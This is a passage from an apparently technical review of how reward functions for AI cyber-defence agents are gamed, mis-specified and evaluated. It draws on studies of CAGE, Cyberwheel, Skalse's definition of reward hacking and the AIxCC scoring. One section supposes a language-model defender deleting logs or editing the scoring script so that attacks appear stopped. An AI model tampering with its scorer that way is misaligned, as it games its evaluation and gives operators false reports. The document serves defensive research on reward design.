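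Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards that match the goal as the default for cyber defence, but do not claim they are always better. They acknowledge that they tested only two algorithms and a few dense rewards, and that real attackers adapt and do not take turns. The MiniCAGE tests used only the B-line attacker. Bates and colleagues also acknowledge that the sparse positive reward works partly because each episode begins in or near the state it rewards. A defender installed after an intrusion has begun would not have that advantage.

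None of the five rewards used potential-based shaping, so the study's argument against dense rewards does not apply to it. A designer could combine shaping with the sparse positive reward, keeping that reward to define the goal and using the negative of the number of compromised nodes as the potential. The obvious setting to test this is the one in *Less is more?* where the defender moves first without decoys, because the sparse reward alone did badly there and the dense one did better.

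## How composite rewards are gamed and mis-specified

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal, so it cannot correct a reward that makes a harmful policy optimal. It may even help the defender learn that policy sooner.

### Wrong objective, wrong measurement or failed learning

A trained defender can behave badly for three reasons. The reward may omit something the operator cares about or give it the wrong weight. The reward terms may be sensible but calculated from incorrect measurements. Or training may have failed to find a good policy even though the reward ranks it highest.

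To tell these apart, a designer can hand-write a policy that the operator would accept, run it in the same simulator, and compare its return with the trained defender's. If the trained defender's return is lower, the learning has failed. This happened to the defenders that Bates and colleagues trained with the simple dense reward on the 50-node Yawning Titan network with the attacker moving first.

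If the badly behaved defender scores higher than the hand-written policy, the designer can recalculate both returns using the documented reward and the simulator's true state. If the hand-written policy then scores higher, the original reward was measured incorrectly. In CAGE 4, this check would expose the points that KEEP lost for restorations that never happened. If the badly behaved defender still scores higher, the objective itself is wrong. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately created this kind of error by leaving three servers out of the CAGE 2 reward.

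Bugs in the simulated network need a separate check. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents in low-fidelity simulators can learn from artefacts and perform very well in simulation, then behave poorly and unpredictably in the real world. A defender might win because a simulated firewall blocks traffic that a real one would let through. Fixing the firewall would remove that behaviour, but an agent trained on a wrong objective would still behave badly on a perfect replica of the network.

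More training helps only when the problem is a failure to learn. If the objective or measurement is wrong, more training can make the defender worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which the measured reward and performance on the designer's real aim improved together at first. Performance on the real aim then suddenly collapsed while the measured reward kept rising, so a designer who watched only the training curve would have seen steady progress.

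### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues call the designer's real aim the true reward and the reward used in training the proxy. The two are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here *J* is the expected return. A defender that switches from π to π′ earns more training reward but does worse at what the operator actually wants. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning no switch that raises the proxy return lowers the true return.

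The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house. The same arithmetic applies to a defender that protects some of three servers:

| True values of the servers | Values in the reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The omitted server is never worth more than one that counts |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Protecting the first server scores higher than protecting the other two |
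| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two servers are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Protecting the first two scores higher than protecting the third, which is worth more |

Omitting a detail from a reward function is harmless in some cases but harmful in others that look similar. For example, CAGE 2 applies the same penalty to every server the attacker controls, which is safe only if no server is worth much more than the rest.

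The "No" entries also depend on the defender never acting at random. In the top row, a defender that protects only the first server in one episode out of ten, and nothing in the others, has an average reward of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1. A defender that always protects only the third server has an average reward of 0 but a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a small change in the probabilities can always expose a difference between the two rewards. The result still holds when comparing only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

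PPO learns stochastic policies, so the result suggests that almost any simplified reward for a PPO defender is hackable. But for a finite list of policies, such as ten finished defenders that an operator is choosing between, any true reward has a different and still informative proxy that is unhackable on that list.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a reward as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that make it so, and it applies equally to policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which are usually less worrying. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They advise treating reward learning as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

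*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the earlier definition. In network defence, the reference could be the procedure that human analysts follow now. A defender that wasted some effort on easy points but still protected the network better than the analysts would not count as hacking its reward. The choice of reference matters, because most defenders would avoid being classed as reward hacking if they were compared with doing nothing.

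### What happens to an objective the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that people value. In the model, people want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could still increase its reward by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. In CAGE 2, time is one such resource, because the agent can't use the same step on both an unrewarded server and a rewarded one.

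Gains in other attributes may make up for a low value in one. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which they do not, and the overall value falls below any chosen level. First, states far enough away in any direction must either exceed the cost limit or have an overall value below the chosen level. (Formally, for each level of value, the set of states within the cost limit and at or above that level must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The theorem also assumes that value and cost are continuous and increase with every attribute.

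An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why the lower limit matters. Let *x* be security and *y* be user service, and let the true value be *x* + *y*. A state is feasible if $2^x + 2^y$ is at most 20, and the reward counts only *x*. The first two rows below use Neth's numbers, and the last lowers the limit on service.

| Starting security and service | Lowest possible service | Final security and service | Value at the start | Value at the end |
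|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0 | 4.25, 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 4.25, 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2, 2 | −10 | 4.32, −10 | 4 | −5.68 |

Service falls to its minimum every time. In the middle row, the operator still gains slightly because the network started in a poor state and service could not fall far.

Neth objects that the theorem excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level. This matters for cyber simulators, where a fixed number of hosts and steps limits the total harm. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every feasible state in which it reaches its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, optimising the reward will eventually leave people worse off than they started. An operator can check it by asking whether any improvement in security could make up for losing all user service.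 If not, leaving service out of the reward is dangerous.

Both results describe the end point of optimisation but not how quickly training approaches it. Training may stop long before the defender has sacrificed everything the reward leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the agent keep the omitted attributes at their original levels, or that people revise the reward regularly as the state changes. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first place. Neth instead suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and looking for a better proxy. A designer can do this by saving copies of the defender during training and checking user service on each one.

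The remedy is easier for individual assets, because an operator usually has a list of them. Giving every host a small default penalty ensures that none has a weight of zero. The designer also has to update the list, since a database installed after training will be missing from the reward.

### Bonuses that pay more than once

A bonus for a useful event can encourage the defender to make the event happen again. The potential size of this incentive can be calculated from the reward values that Doppalapudi and colleagues published for Cyberwheel, but no study has reported a defender behaving this way.

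Suppose an attacker sweeps the network for live hosts, scans their ports, gathers information and then triggers a decoy. The defender loses 1, 2 and 5 points for the first three actions and earns 15 for the decoy, a net gain of 7. If the cycle takes four steps and uses one decoy, the recurring cost is 0.4, which leaves 6.6. Repeating the cycle 25 times in a 100-step episode would earn the defender about 165 points. A defender that isolated the attacker's host at the end of the first cycle would earn 6 points before recurring costs and nothing afterwards, because there is no reward for a network with no attacker. The reward would therefore strongly favour keeping the attacker over evicting it.

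Keeping an attacker busy with decoys can be a sensible strategy, but the reward also makes the defender too tolerant of failure. If the attacker slips past the decoy, moves to a real host, escalates its privileges and causes its final damage, the penalties for those actions total 80. Let *q* be the chance that this happens in a cycle. The average gain, before recurring costs, is

$$-8 + 15(1-q) - 80q = 7 - 95q$$

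The cycle therefore increases the defender's net reward as long as *q* is below about 7 per cent. If *q* is 5 per cent, the defender would gain about 1.85 points per cycle after recurring deductions. Over 20 cycles, the attacker would have a 64 per cent chance of causing its final damage at least once.

The loop exists only if an attacker that hits a decoy starts again and the bonus can be earned repeatedly, and Doppalapudi and colleagues do not state whether either is true. It would also disappear if the simulator counted a move into a decoy as a successful move, which carries a penalty of 10, because each cycle would then lose 3 points. Their measures, however, distinguish decoy hits from successful moves. With the best language model in control, the attacker's actions failed or hit a decoy in 88 per cent of steps on the largest network. The attacker could have been diverted repeatedly,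 or it could have been isolated and unable to do anything. In either case, the language model had not trained on the reward, so it could not have learnt the loop from it.

*Trident* (2026), which trains attackers to break learnt defences, found a similar loop on the attacker's side when it tested Cyberwheel with and without a penalty for touching decoys. Without the penalty, the attacker repeatedly collected rewards for damaging decoys while the defender collected rewards for diverting it, so both sides' rewards rose even though they were meant to be opponents. With the penalty, the attacker learnt to avoid decoys and attack real servers, and the defender's reward fell. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a repeatable bonus in this simulator, and that a high defender reward may reflect a badly trained attacker.

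The rewards that a language model wrote for Mukherjee and colleagues allow another loop. In the first proactive version, placing a decoy earned 20 points and removing one lost 10, while the recurring values of the two actions cancelled out. A defender that had reached a limit on the number of decoys could gain about 10 points every two steps by removing one and putting it back, which left the network unchanged.

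Designers can look for reward loops by adding up the rewards over any sequence of events that returns the network to an earlier state. If the total is positive, the defender has a reason to repeat the sequence. Giving a bonus only once per intrusion limits the gain. Replacing the bonus with potential-based shaping avoids the problem because the added rewards cancel over the loop. Designers can also drop the bonus and rely on the penalties for a successful attack to motivate the defender.

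### Isolation and decoys that cost too little

A defender has little reason to keep users connected if its reward doesn't penalise disconnecting them. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) explains that a defender rewarded only for protecting its "flags", the assets the attacker wants, could immediately shut off the whole system and leave the attacker with nothing to do. The paper uses this argument to justify its reward design, which penalises the defender for each defence. The penalty recurs at every step while the defence is active, and the reward has no positive terms, so the best possible return is zero.

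Without a penalty for restorations, some Yawning Titan defenders came close to this extreme by restoring a node at every step. A penalty that is too small does not solve the problem. In *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator in which actions take time to complete, the defender in a ransomware scenario earns 5 points for isolating a compromised host and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Ignoring the cost of the action itself, isolation has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of compromise exceeds about 29 per cent. At that threshold, more than two-thirds of the isolated hosts would be clean.

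The penalty for an outage can also depend on who causes it. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) adds actions to CAGE 2 that isolate and reconnect hosts. The penalty for isolation is 0.2 for a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for the operational server, the most important server in the factory. The attacker cannot disrupt the operational server while it is isolated, and the penalty for such a disruption is 10. The penalty for an outage of this server is therefore 20 times as large when the attacker causes it. If the isolation penalty applies in every step, keeping the server offline improves the expected reward whenever the chance that the attacker would otherwise disrupt it in that step exceeds 5 per cent. If the penalty applies only once, the defender could disconnect the server for the whole episode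 for a total penalty of 0.5.

Tholl and colleagues report total rewards, so readers cannot tell whether their defenders took advantage of this. Their design rightly requires the defender to remove the intruder even after isolating a host, because the attacker keeps its foothold there and can use it again once the host reconnects. A designer could correct the imbalance by applying the same penalty for each step in which users cannot reach the server, whether the attacker or the defender is responsible.

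The limit on recurring costs in Cyberwheel creates another kind of free action. This is again calculated from the published values, not observed behaviour. Recurring costs stop rising at 1.5 per step, so every decoy after the fifteenth adds nothing to the total. If a defender places one decoy in every step of a 100-step episode, the recurring cost reaches the limit at step 15 and totals 139.5 over the episode. A defender that stopped after 15 decoys would incur the same total. Without the limit, the first defender's total would be 505.

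A decoy placed at the start of the episode normally loses the defender 10 points in total, so the 15-point bonus alone justifies it only if the chance of earning that bonus is at least 67 per cent. Once the defender reaches the limit, any chance is enough. Decoys and isolated hosts also share the limit. After placing 15 decoys, a defender that isolates a host for the remaining 85 steps loses 1 point instead of 9.5. The decoys therefore reduce the penalty for disconnecting users, which the designers presumably did not intend.

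Cyberwheel's software lets experimenters set a maximum number of decoys. This would stop the defender from placing decoys indefinitely, but a maximum of 15 or more would still let it reach the limit and isolate hosts with little penalty. Doppalapudi and colleagues do not report setting a maximum. Removing the limit, or raising it in proportion to the size of the network, would keep a penalty on every action.

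### Many small losses to avoid a large one

Designers often give a disaster a very large penalty so that the defender avoids it, but the penalty also determines how much ordinary disruption the defender will cause to reduce the risk. In the *NetForge RL* scenarios that involve industrial equipment, the defender loses 10,000 points if an attacker physically destroys a programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs machinery. If the defender loses 2 points for isolating a clean host in these scenarios, as it does in the ransomware one, then an isolation is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of destruction by more than one in 5,000.

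Some operators would accept that rate, for instance if the controller keeps a chemical plant safe. The mistake is to choose 10,000 because it sounds serious, without checking the trade-offs it implies. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward made a milder version of this trade, restoring hosts often and allowing very few disruptions of the operational server.

A weighted sum encourages the trade because it penalises the hundredth interruption no more than the first. Users may tolerate one restart a month but stop relying on a machine that restarts every hour. A designer can increase the penalty for each interruption as the same users suffer more of them, or limit interventions. A limit also exposes the conflict, because if the defender cannot prevent the disaster within it, the operator has to decide which limit to relax.

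Compressing the reward does not solve the problem. *NetForge RL* provides a version of its reward that uses the hyperbolic tangent to fit values between −1 and 1, so that researchers can report results from scenarios with different scales. If a designer trained an agent on such a reward without first dividing the values by a large enough number, a loss of 5 would become −0.9999 and a loss of 10,000 would become −1. The defender would then receive almost the same penalty for a minor setback as for the destruction of a controller.

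### Fewer alerts without fewer intrusions

On a live network, an operator might count alerts as a substitute for counting intrusions. The defender could then raise its reward by making the detector less sensitive, adding exceptions to the detection rules, or cutting off the machine that collects the detector's reports.

The detector from the earlier example shows how strong this incentive can be. Its 100,000 checks produced 1,094 alarms, of which 95 were correct. If the defender loses 1 point for every alarm, switching off the detector saves 1,094 points, more than 11 times as many as removing all the intruders, which saves at most 95.

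Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. In reward gaming, the agent earns an inappropriate reward without such interference, as in the decoy loop. Skalse and colleagues note that the boundary is imprecise, because a reward function could penalise tampering if the state recorded the tampering's effects.

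The simulators avoid tampering in training because they calculate the reward from each host's true state, which the defender cannot falsify. The risk appears if an operator continues training on a live network or selects defenders by how many alerts they leave behind. The simplest protection is to keep the detectors and logs outside the defender's control. Operators can also stage harmless test attacks and check that the expected alerts still arrive.

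Rewarding the defender for each detection would create the opposite problem. Cyberwheel's bonus of 10 for catching an attacker exceeds the total penalty of 8 for letting the attacker complete its reconnaissance, so the defender receives more reward for catching an attacker late than for preventing the intrusion.

### Provoking the defender into disrupting its own network

An attacker who knows how the defender weighs false alarms against missed intrusions can use the defender's responses to cause harm. For example, the attacker can trick the defender into disconnecting a machine without having to take over that machine.

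Under the published Cyberwheel values, the defender should isolate a host when the chance of compromise exceeds about 31 per cent. In the earlier detection example, one alarm raised the chance to 8.7 per cent, and a second independent alarm would raise it to 90 per cent. An attacker could therefore get a clean machine isolated by sending it two bursts of suspicious traffic. Each mistaken isolation is permanent and reduces the defender's reward by 11 points.

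The defender is vulnerable because it learnt how reliable alarms are from an attacker that never faked them. Suppose it instead trains against attackers that trigger enough false alarms to raise the false positive rate from 1 to 10 per cent. Two alarms then imply only an 8.3 per cent chance that the machine is compromised, so the defender leaves it connected. But real intrusions produce the same alarms, so the defender would leave the machine connected during those too. The attacker benefits whether the defender acts on the alarms or ignores them, unless the defender can get better evidence, for example by inspecting the machine directly.

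Knowing the reward also helps the attacker choose when to strike. During a CAGE 4 mission, the penalty for restoring a machine in the active operational zone can be ten times as large as it was before the mission. An attacker seeking the most disruption would wait for the mission to begin before triggering alarms there. Even without a copy of the reward function, it could send suspicious traffic to a few unimportant machines and see how much it takes for the defender to disconnect one.

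Some research environments include attackers that deceive the defender. Hicks and colleagues describe FARLAND, an early framework for training network defenders, in which the attacker can manipulate what the defender observes as well as infiltrate the network. *Trident* adds evidence that attackers can learn to lower a defender's reward, though by avoiding decoys rather than by provoking needless isolation. A direct test of whether attackers can provoke isolation would reward the attacker for every user connection that fails, including those the defender blocks, and then compare how much service users lose with and without the attacker's false alarms.

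Such a test needs an attacker with its own reward. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, it omits any disruption that the defender's reward omits, so the attacker would never discover that it could cause that disruption.

Operators can limit the damage by making isolation temporary, capping the number of machines the defender can disconnect in an hour, and requiring a person's approval beyond that. However, an attacker who knows about the cap can use up the allowance with false alarms before starting the real attack. Reserving part of the allowance for critical machines makes this harder.

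### When a language model can reach the scorer

A language model that defends a network without further training has never received the reward, so it cannot have learnt to exploit it by trial and error. It could still work out a loophole if its instructions describe how it will be scored. The language models that Doppalapudi and colleagues tested had no action that could change the scoring. A language model with access to a command line could delete log entries, edit the script that counts compromised hosts, or mark an incident as resolved.

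This also makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose a language model contains the attacker in 40 of 100 simulated incidents, fails in 40, and alters the log in the other 20 so that the attack appears to have stopped. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the altered cases count as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and 50 per cent if the researchers exclude them. Excluding them also hides the behaviour that should worry an operator most. The designer should run the scorer on a separate system that the model cannot reach, and report the number of altered cases alongside the success rate.

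## Evaluating a defender without relying on its training reward

Even when nobody tampers with the scorer, a high return shows only that a defender did well on one reward. Bates and colleagues trained some defenders in Yawning Titan with the sparse negative reward, which penalises them only when the attacker holds every node. With the attacker moving first and decoys available, these defenders had an average return of 0.0, the best possible, although the attacker still held 9.3 nodes on average.

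The next table compares returns with the ground truth score (lower is better) for defenders that could only scan and restore. The attacker moved first, and the values are averages over all network sizes.

| Training reward | Average return | Ground truth score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| Sparse negative | −10.8 | 8.0 |
| Simple dense | −646.9 | 3.2 |
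| Complex dense | −662.4 | 3.8 |

The sparse negative defenders rank well above both dense groups by return, although they let the attacker hold more than twice as many nodes. The top two groups kept their networks equally clean, but their returns differ by 25.

Even a change of scale prevents a direct comparison of returns. Tholl and colleagues rescaled the CAGE 2 reward to between −2.5 and 2.5 per step. They report that returns of −200 and −50 under the original reward become 3.68 and 60.92 under the new one. The better policy still scores higher, but the same improvement is a 75 per cent reduction in losses on the original scale and a 16-fold increase in return on the new one. A percentage improvement in return therefore means little unless the reader knows how the designer scaled the reward.

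### When the weights decide the ranking

Scoring every defender with the same formula makes the totals comparable, but the ranking may still depend on the weights. Suppose agent A averages 10 units of compromise and 2 of disruption, while agent B averages 4 and 10. If compromise has a weight of 1 and disruption a weight of *w*, their total losses are

$$L_A = 10 + 2w \qquad L_B = 4 + 10w$$

The two are equal when *w* is 0.75. Agent B is better below that weight, and agent A is better above it.

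| Weight on disruption | Loss of agent A | Loss of agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 6.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | B |
| 0.75 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Tie |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | A |
| 1.5 | 13 | 19 | A |

A paper that scored both agents with a weight of 0.5 would declare B the winner, and one that used a weight of 1 would declare A the winner, from identical test results. For any two agents that each do better on one objective, the weight at which the ranking changes is

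$$w^* = \frac{c_A - c_B}{d_B - d_A}$$

where *c* is an agent's average compromise and *d* its average disruption. Evaluators can turn this into a procedure:

1. Report the average for each objective separately, in physical units such as host-hours, along with the worst cases.
2. Ask the operator for the lowest and highest weights they would consider reasonable.
3. Calculate the totals across that range and state every weight at which the ranking changes.
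4. Repeat the calculation on resampled test results to show how uncertain those weights are.

The last step can change the conclusion. Suppose agent B's advantage on compromise could be anywhere from 5 to 7 units, and agent A's advantage on disruption anywhere from 7 to 9. The weight at which the ranking changes could then be anywhere from 0.56 to 1. An operator who puts the weight at 0.3 can choose B with some confidence, but one who puts it at 0.8 needs more test episodes.

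Adding a candidate can also change which agent is best. An agent C that averages 6 units of compromise and 5 of disruption would be the best of the three for any weight between 0.4 and 1.33, including the weight at which A and B tie.

The same calculation applies to the earlier MiniCAGE results, where the sparse positive defenders restored fewer hosts than the standard ones but allowed more disruptions of the operational server. On these two measures alone, the sparse positive defenders are better unless the operator would accept more than about 77 restorations to prevent one disruption. CAGE 2 sets this rate at 10 restorations per disruption.

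Published weights often come from earlier work. Mujtaba and colleagues took the weights in their damage score from an earlier study and did not tune them, and they describe such weights as application-dependent. Their weights favour confidentiality. If an operator swapped the weights for confidentiality and integrity, an attack on the web server would count twice as much as one on the database server, instead of half as much. The defenders that protected integrity, which seemed to achieve little on the larger networks, could then look much better.

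### How much of a difference is chance

Rice and colleagues measured how much CAGE 4 scores vary by chance. The standard evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the defender, which chooses its actions partly at random. When they tested the same policy repeatedly on the same 100 network seeds, its average score differed by up to 14.9 points between runs, more than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard.

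Training adds far more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in the training code for KEEP and trained it from scratch with three seeds. The resulting defenders averaged between −317 and −190, compared with −191 for the released version. An operator choosing between finished defenders needs to know only how much each one's results vary between tests, but a researcher who claims one training method is better than another has to repeat the training as well. Hicks and colleagues recommend several independent training runs for this reason, and note that cyber defence papers often leave out this analysis.

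Measures separate from the training reward can also mislead if their definitions are unclear. Rice and colleagues used KEEP's own criterion to judge restorations by KEEP and by a defender that follows a hand-written rule. The criterion justified 65.2 per cent of the rule-based defender's restorations and 45.6 per cent of KEEP's. Yet the rule-based defender scored 333 points lower than KEEP when it sent commands without waiting for agents to finish earlier ones, almost entirely because the simulator penalises every restoration request. When it waited, the test did not detect a difference between their scores. The share of justified restorations also depends on whether they are judged against the machine's true state or the evidence the defender had at the time.

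Rice and colleagues examined five published tables that compare CAGE 4 defenders or attackers. None includes all four details needed to compare the numbers: the exact version of the defender, how it samples its actions, how the measures are defined, and which attacker it faced.

### A joint score that trivial strategies cannot win

Competitions and automated tests often need a single score, and a badly chosen one can reward strategies that make no attempt at the task. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a score to avoid this. They studied guards, which are programs that decide whether a language-model agent may make a given call to an external tool. In their benchmark, a malicious tool behaves normally during three trial calls and does harm only if the final call has certain settings. The guard must execute or reject the final call.

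Let *M* be the percentage of malicious calls that the guard accepts and *N* the percentage of normal calls that it rejects. A plain average of the two success rates is

$$U = \frac{(100 - M) + (100 - N)}{2}$$

A guard that rejects every call stops all the malicious ones but also blocks all the normal ones, so it scores 50. A guard that accepts every call also scores 50. Both would beat a guard that tries to tell the calls apart and is wrong slightly more often than right, even though neither examines the calls.

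The researchers' score, GuardedJoint, subtracts a further cost for each kind of failure and sets negative results to zero:

$$G = \max\{0,\ U - \rho M - N\}$$

With ρ, the relative penalty for accepting a malicious call, set to 1.5, rejecting everything gives 50 − 100 and accepting everything gives 50 − 150. Both results are negative and so count as zero. The best guard accepted 4.2 per cent of malicious calls, rejected 5.0 per cent of normal ones and scored 84.2.

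The cost ratio ρ still has to be chosen, and its effect is easy to misread. Because the plain average already counts both errors, the formula at ρ = 1.5 simplifies to 100 − 2*M* − 1.5*N*. One percentage point of accepted malicious calls therefore lowers the score 1.33 times as much as one point of rejected normal calls, rather than 1.5 times. At ρ = 3 the ratio is 2.33, although the paper gives it as 3.

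Yan and colleagues call 1.5 a deployment-cost assumption. They tried values from 0.5 to 3 and describe the ranking as stable, but their results show two pairs of guards swapping ranks at 3. The gaps within each pair are small compared with the variation across test groups.

More of the ranking changes in a wider sweep calculated from the published error rates. The table covers three guards tested on unfamiliar tools: VISTA-Guard, which is the researchers' own system, an earlier safeguard called ToolShield, and a simple text classifier.

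| Guard | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected | Score at ρ = 1 | Score at ρ = 1.5 | Score at ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard | 2.4% | 25.5% | 58.2 | 57.0 | 36.6 |
| ToolShield | 8.3% | 26.7% | 47.5 | 43.4 | 0 |
| Text classifier | 0.3% | 37.2% | 43.8 | 43.6 | 41.1 |

ToolShield and the classifier swap ranks when a malicious call is weighted about 1.47 times as heavily as a blocked one, just below the researchers' ratio of 1.5. The classifier overtakes VISTA-Guard at a ratio of about 7.9, which may not seem extreme to an operator who considers a malicious call ten times as bad as a blocked one. However, the researchers tuned the trained guards for 1.5, so retuning them for a higher ratio might restore VISTA-Guard's lead.

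Setting negative scores to zero also hides differences between defenders. A language-model judge that accepted 22 per cent of malicious calls and rejected 80 per cent of normal ones scored zero on the main benchmark, as did a guard that accepted every call. Yan and colleagues publish both error rates beside the score, so readers can distinguish the two.

The score also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 calls were malicious, the best guard, at the same error rates, would let through about four of them and block about 5,000 normal calls. An operator might reject that guard despite its score of 84.2.

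### What the AI Cyber Challenge rewarded

DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ranked seven systems that found and patched software flaws, and awarded $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third. Each challenge score was a sum of points multiplied by an accuracy factor. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out what counted toward the score.

Even the slowest successful patch earned 3 points, while the fastest proof that a flaw existed earned 2. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the points reflect how much each submission helps a software developer. A patch earned more because it fixes the flaw, whereas a proof only demonstrates it. A correct judgement on whether a bug report was genuine earned up to 1 point. Systems could also bundle related findings, which added up to 7 points if the links were right and subtracted the same amount if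 they were wrong.

To earn points, a patch had to stop every known way of triggering the flaw, including any that rival systems had found. A patch that failed the functionality tests earned nothing but did not lower the system's accuracy, because developers normally revise patches after a failed test. Unlike in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, the speed of the patched software did not affect the score, though the organisers considered recognising patches that barely slowed it.

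The organisers had also changed a rule after the semifinal, where systems could submit a patch only for a flaw they had proved themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, the semifinal rule disadvantaged systems that were better at patching flaws than at discovering them. In the final, a system could earn points for a patch without a proof.

Carney gives the results by component in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The last four columns show points before the accuracy factor is applied.

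| Team | Final score | Accurate submissions | Proofs | Patches | Report judgements | Bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 |
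| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

Team Atlanta earned the most points for proofs, patches and bundles, so its win does not depend on how the organisers weighted those three, but second place does. Before the accuracy factor, Theori had 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. The factor reduced Theori's score by 16 points and Trail of Bits' by less than one, which put Trail of Bits second.

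If the organisers had not scored bundles, and accuracy had reduced each total by the same proportion, Theori would have come second by about 161 points to 154. On proofs alone, Trail of Bits would have come fifth. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth because it earned so few points for patches. The organisers intended this ranking because they valued repair over discovery, but someone looking for the best system for finding flaws would need the separate scores.

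DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, counts that do not depend on any weights. It also credits the winner with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but Shellphish's rate on the scoreboard is higher.

### Trained and language-model defenders on three networks

An evaluation can report good results on several separate measures and still be incomplete if it leaves out one objective. Doppalapudi and colleagues compared trained and language-model defenders in Cyberwheel on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. One defender used reinforcement learning for both the planner, which chooses a subnet, and the executor, which chooses the action. Another replaced only the planner with a language model, and a third replaced both.

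The researchers trained the reinforcement learning agents separately for each network. The six language models, which had no such training, ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and two were specialised for cybersecurity. Each entry in the table of selected results gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker moved to a new host, then the percentage in which it carried out its final damaging action, so lower is better for both.

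| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 5.32, 1.22 | 14.88, 5.10 | 17.95, 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B planner, trained executor | 7.15, 16.45 | 11.95, 3.20 | 11.75, 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.05 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B for both | 2.10, 0.60 | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.15, 0.10 |
| Trendyol-70B (cybersecurity) for both | 1.30, 0.05 | 8.70, 2.80 | 14.45, 11.60 |
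| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.60, 4.45 | 17.85, 5.75 | 17.00, 14.10 |

The two strongest language models did well on every network when they controlled both parts. Size alone does not explain this, because Trendyol-70B did almost as badly as the smallest model on the largest network. Replacing only the planner helped on the larger networks but could weaken the defence on the smallest. When Llama-3.3-70B was the planner on that network, the attacker carried out its final action 13 times as often as against the fully trained defender.

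Three language-model planners also had identical results on the largest network, to two decimal places on every measure. The test used the same random seed each time and an executor that always picked its top-rated action, so the planners probably either made the same choices or made different choices that had no effect on the attacker. The researchers did not test a trained planner with a language-model executor, a combination that would help show how much of the improvement came from the executor alone.

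In 20 test episodes on the largest network, the attacker never carried out its final action against Llama-3.3-70B. Even if those episodes were independent, the attacker could succeed in up to about 14 per cent of episodes, at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers may have tested the trained defenders on a different number of steps. Over 20 episodes of 100 steps, every rate should be a multiple of 0.05 per cent, but several of the rates for those defenders, such as 5.32 and 14.88 per cent, are not.

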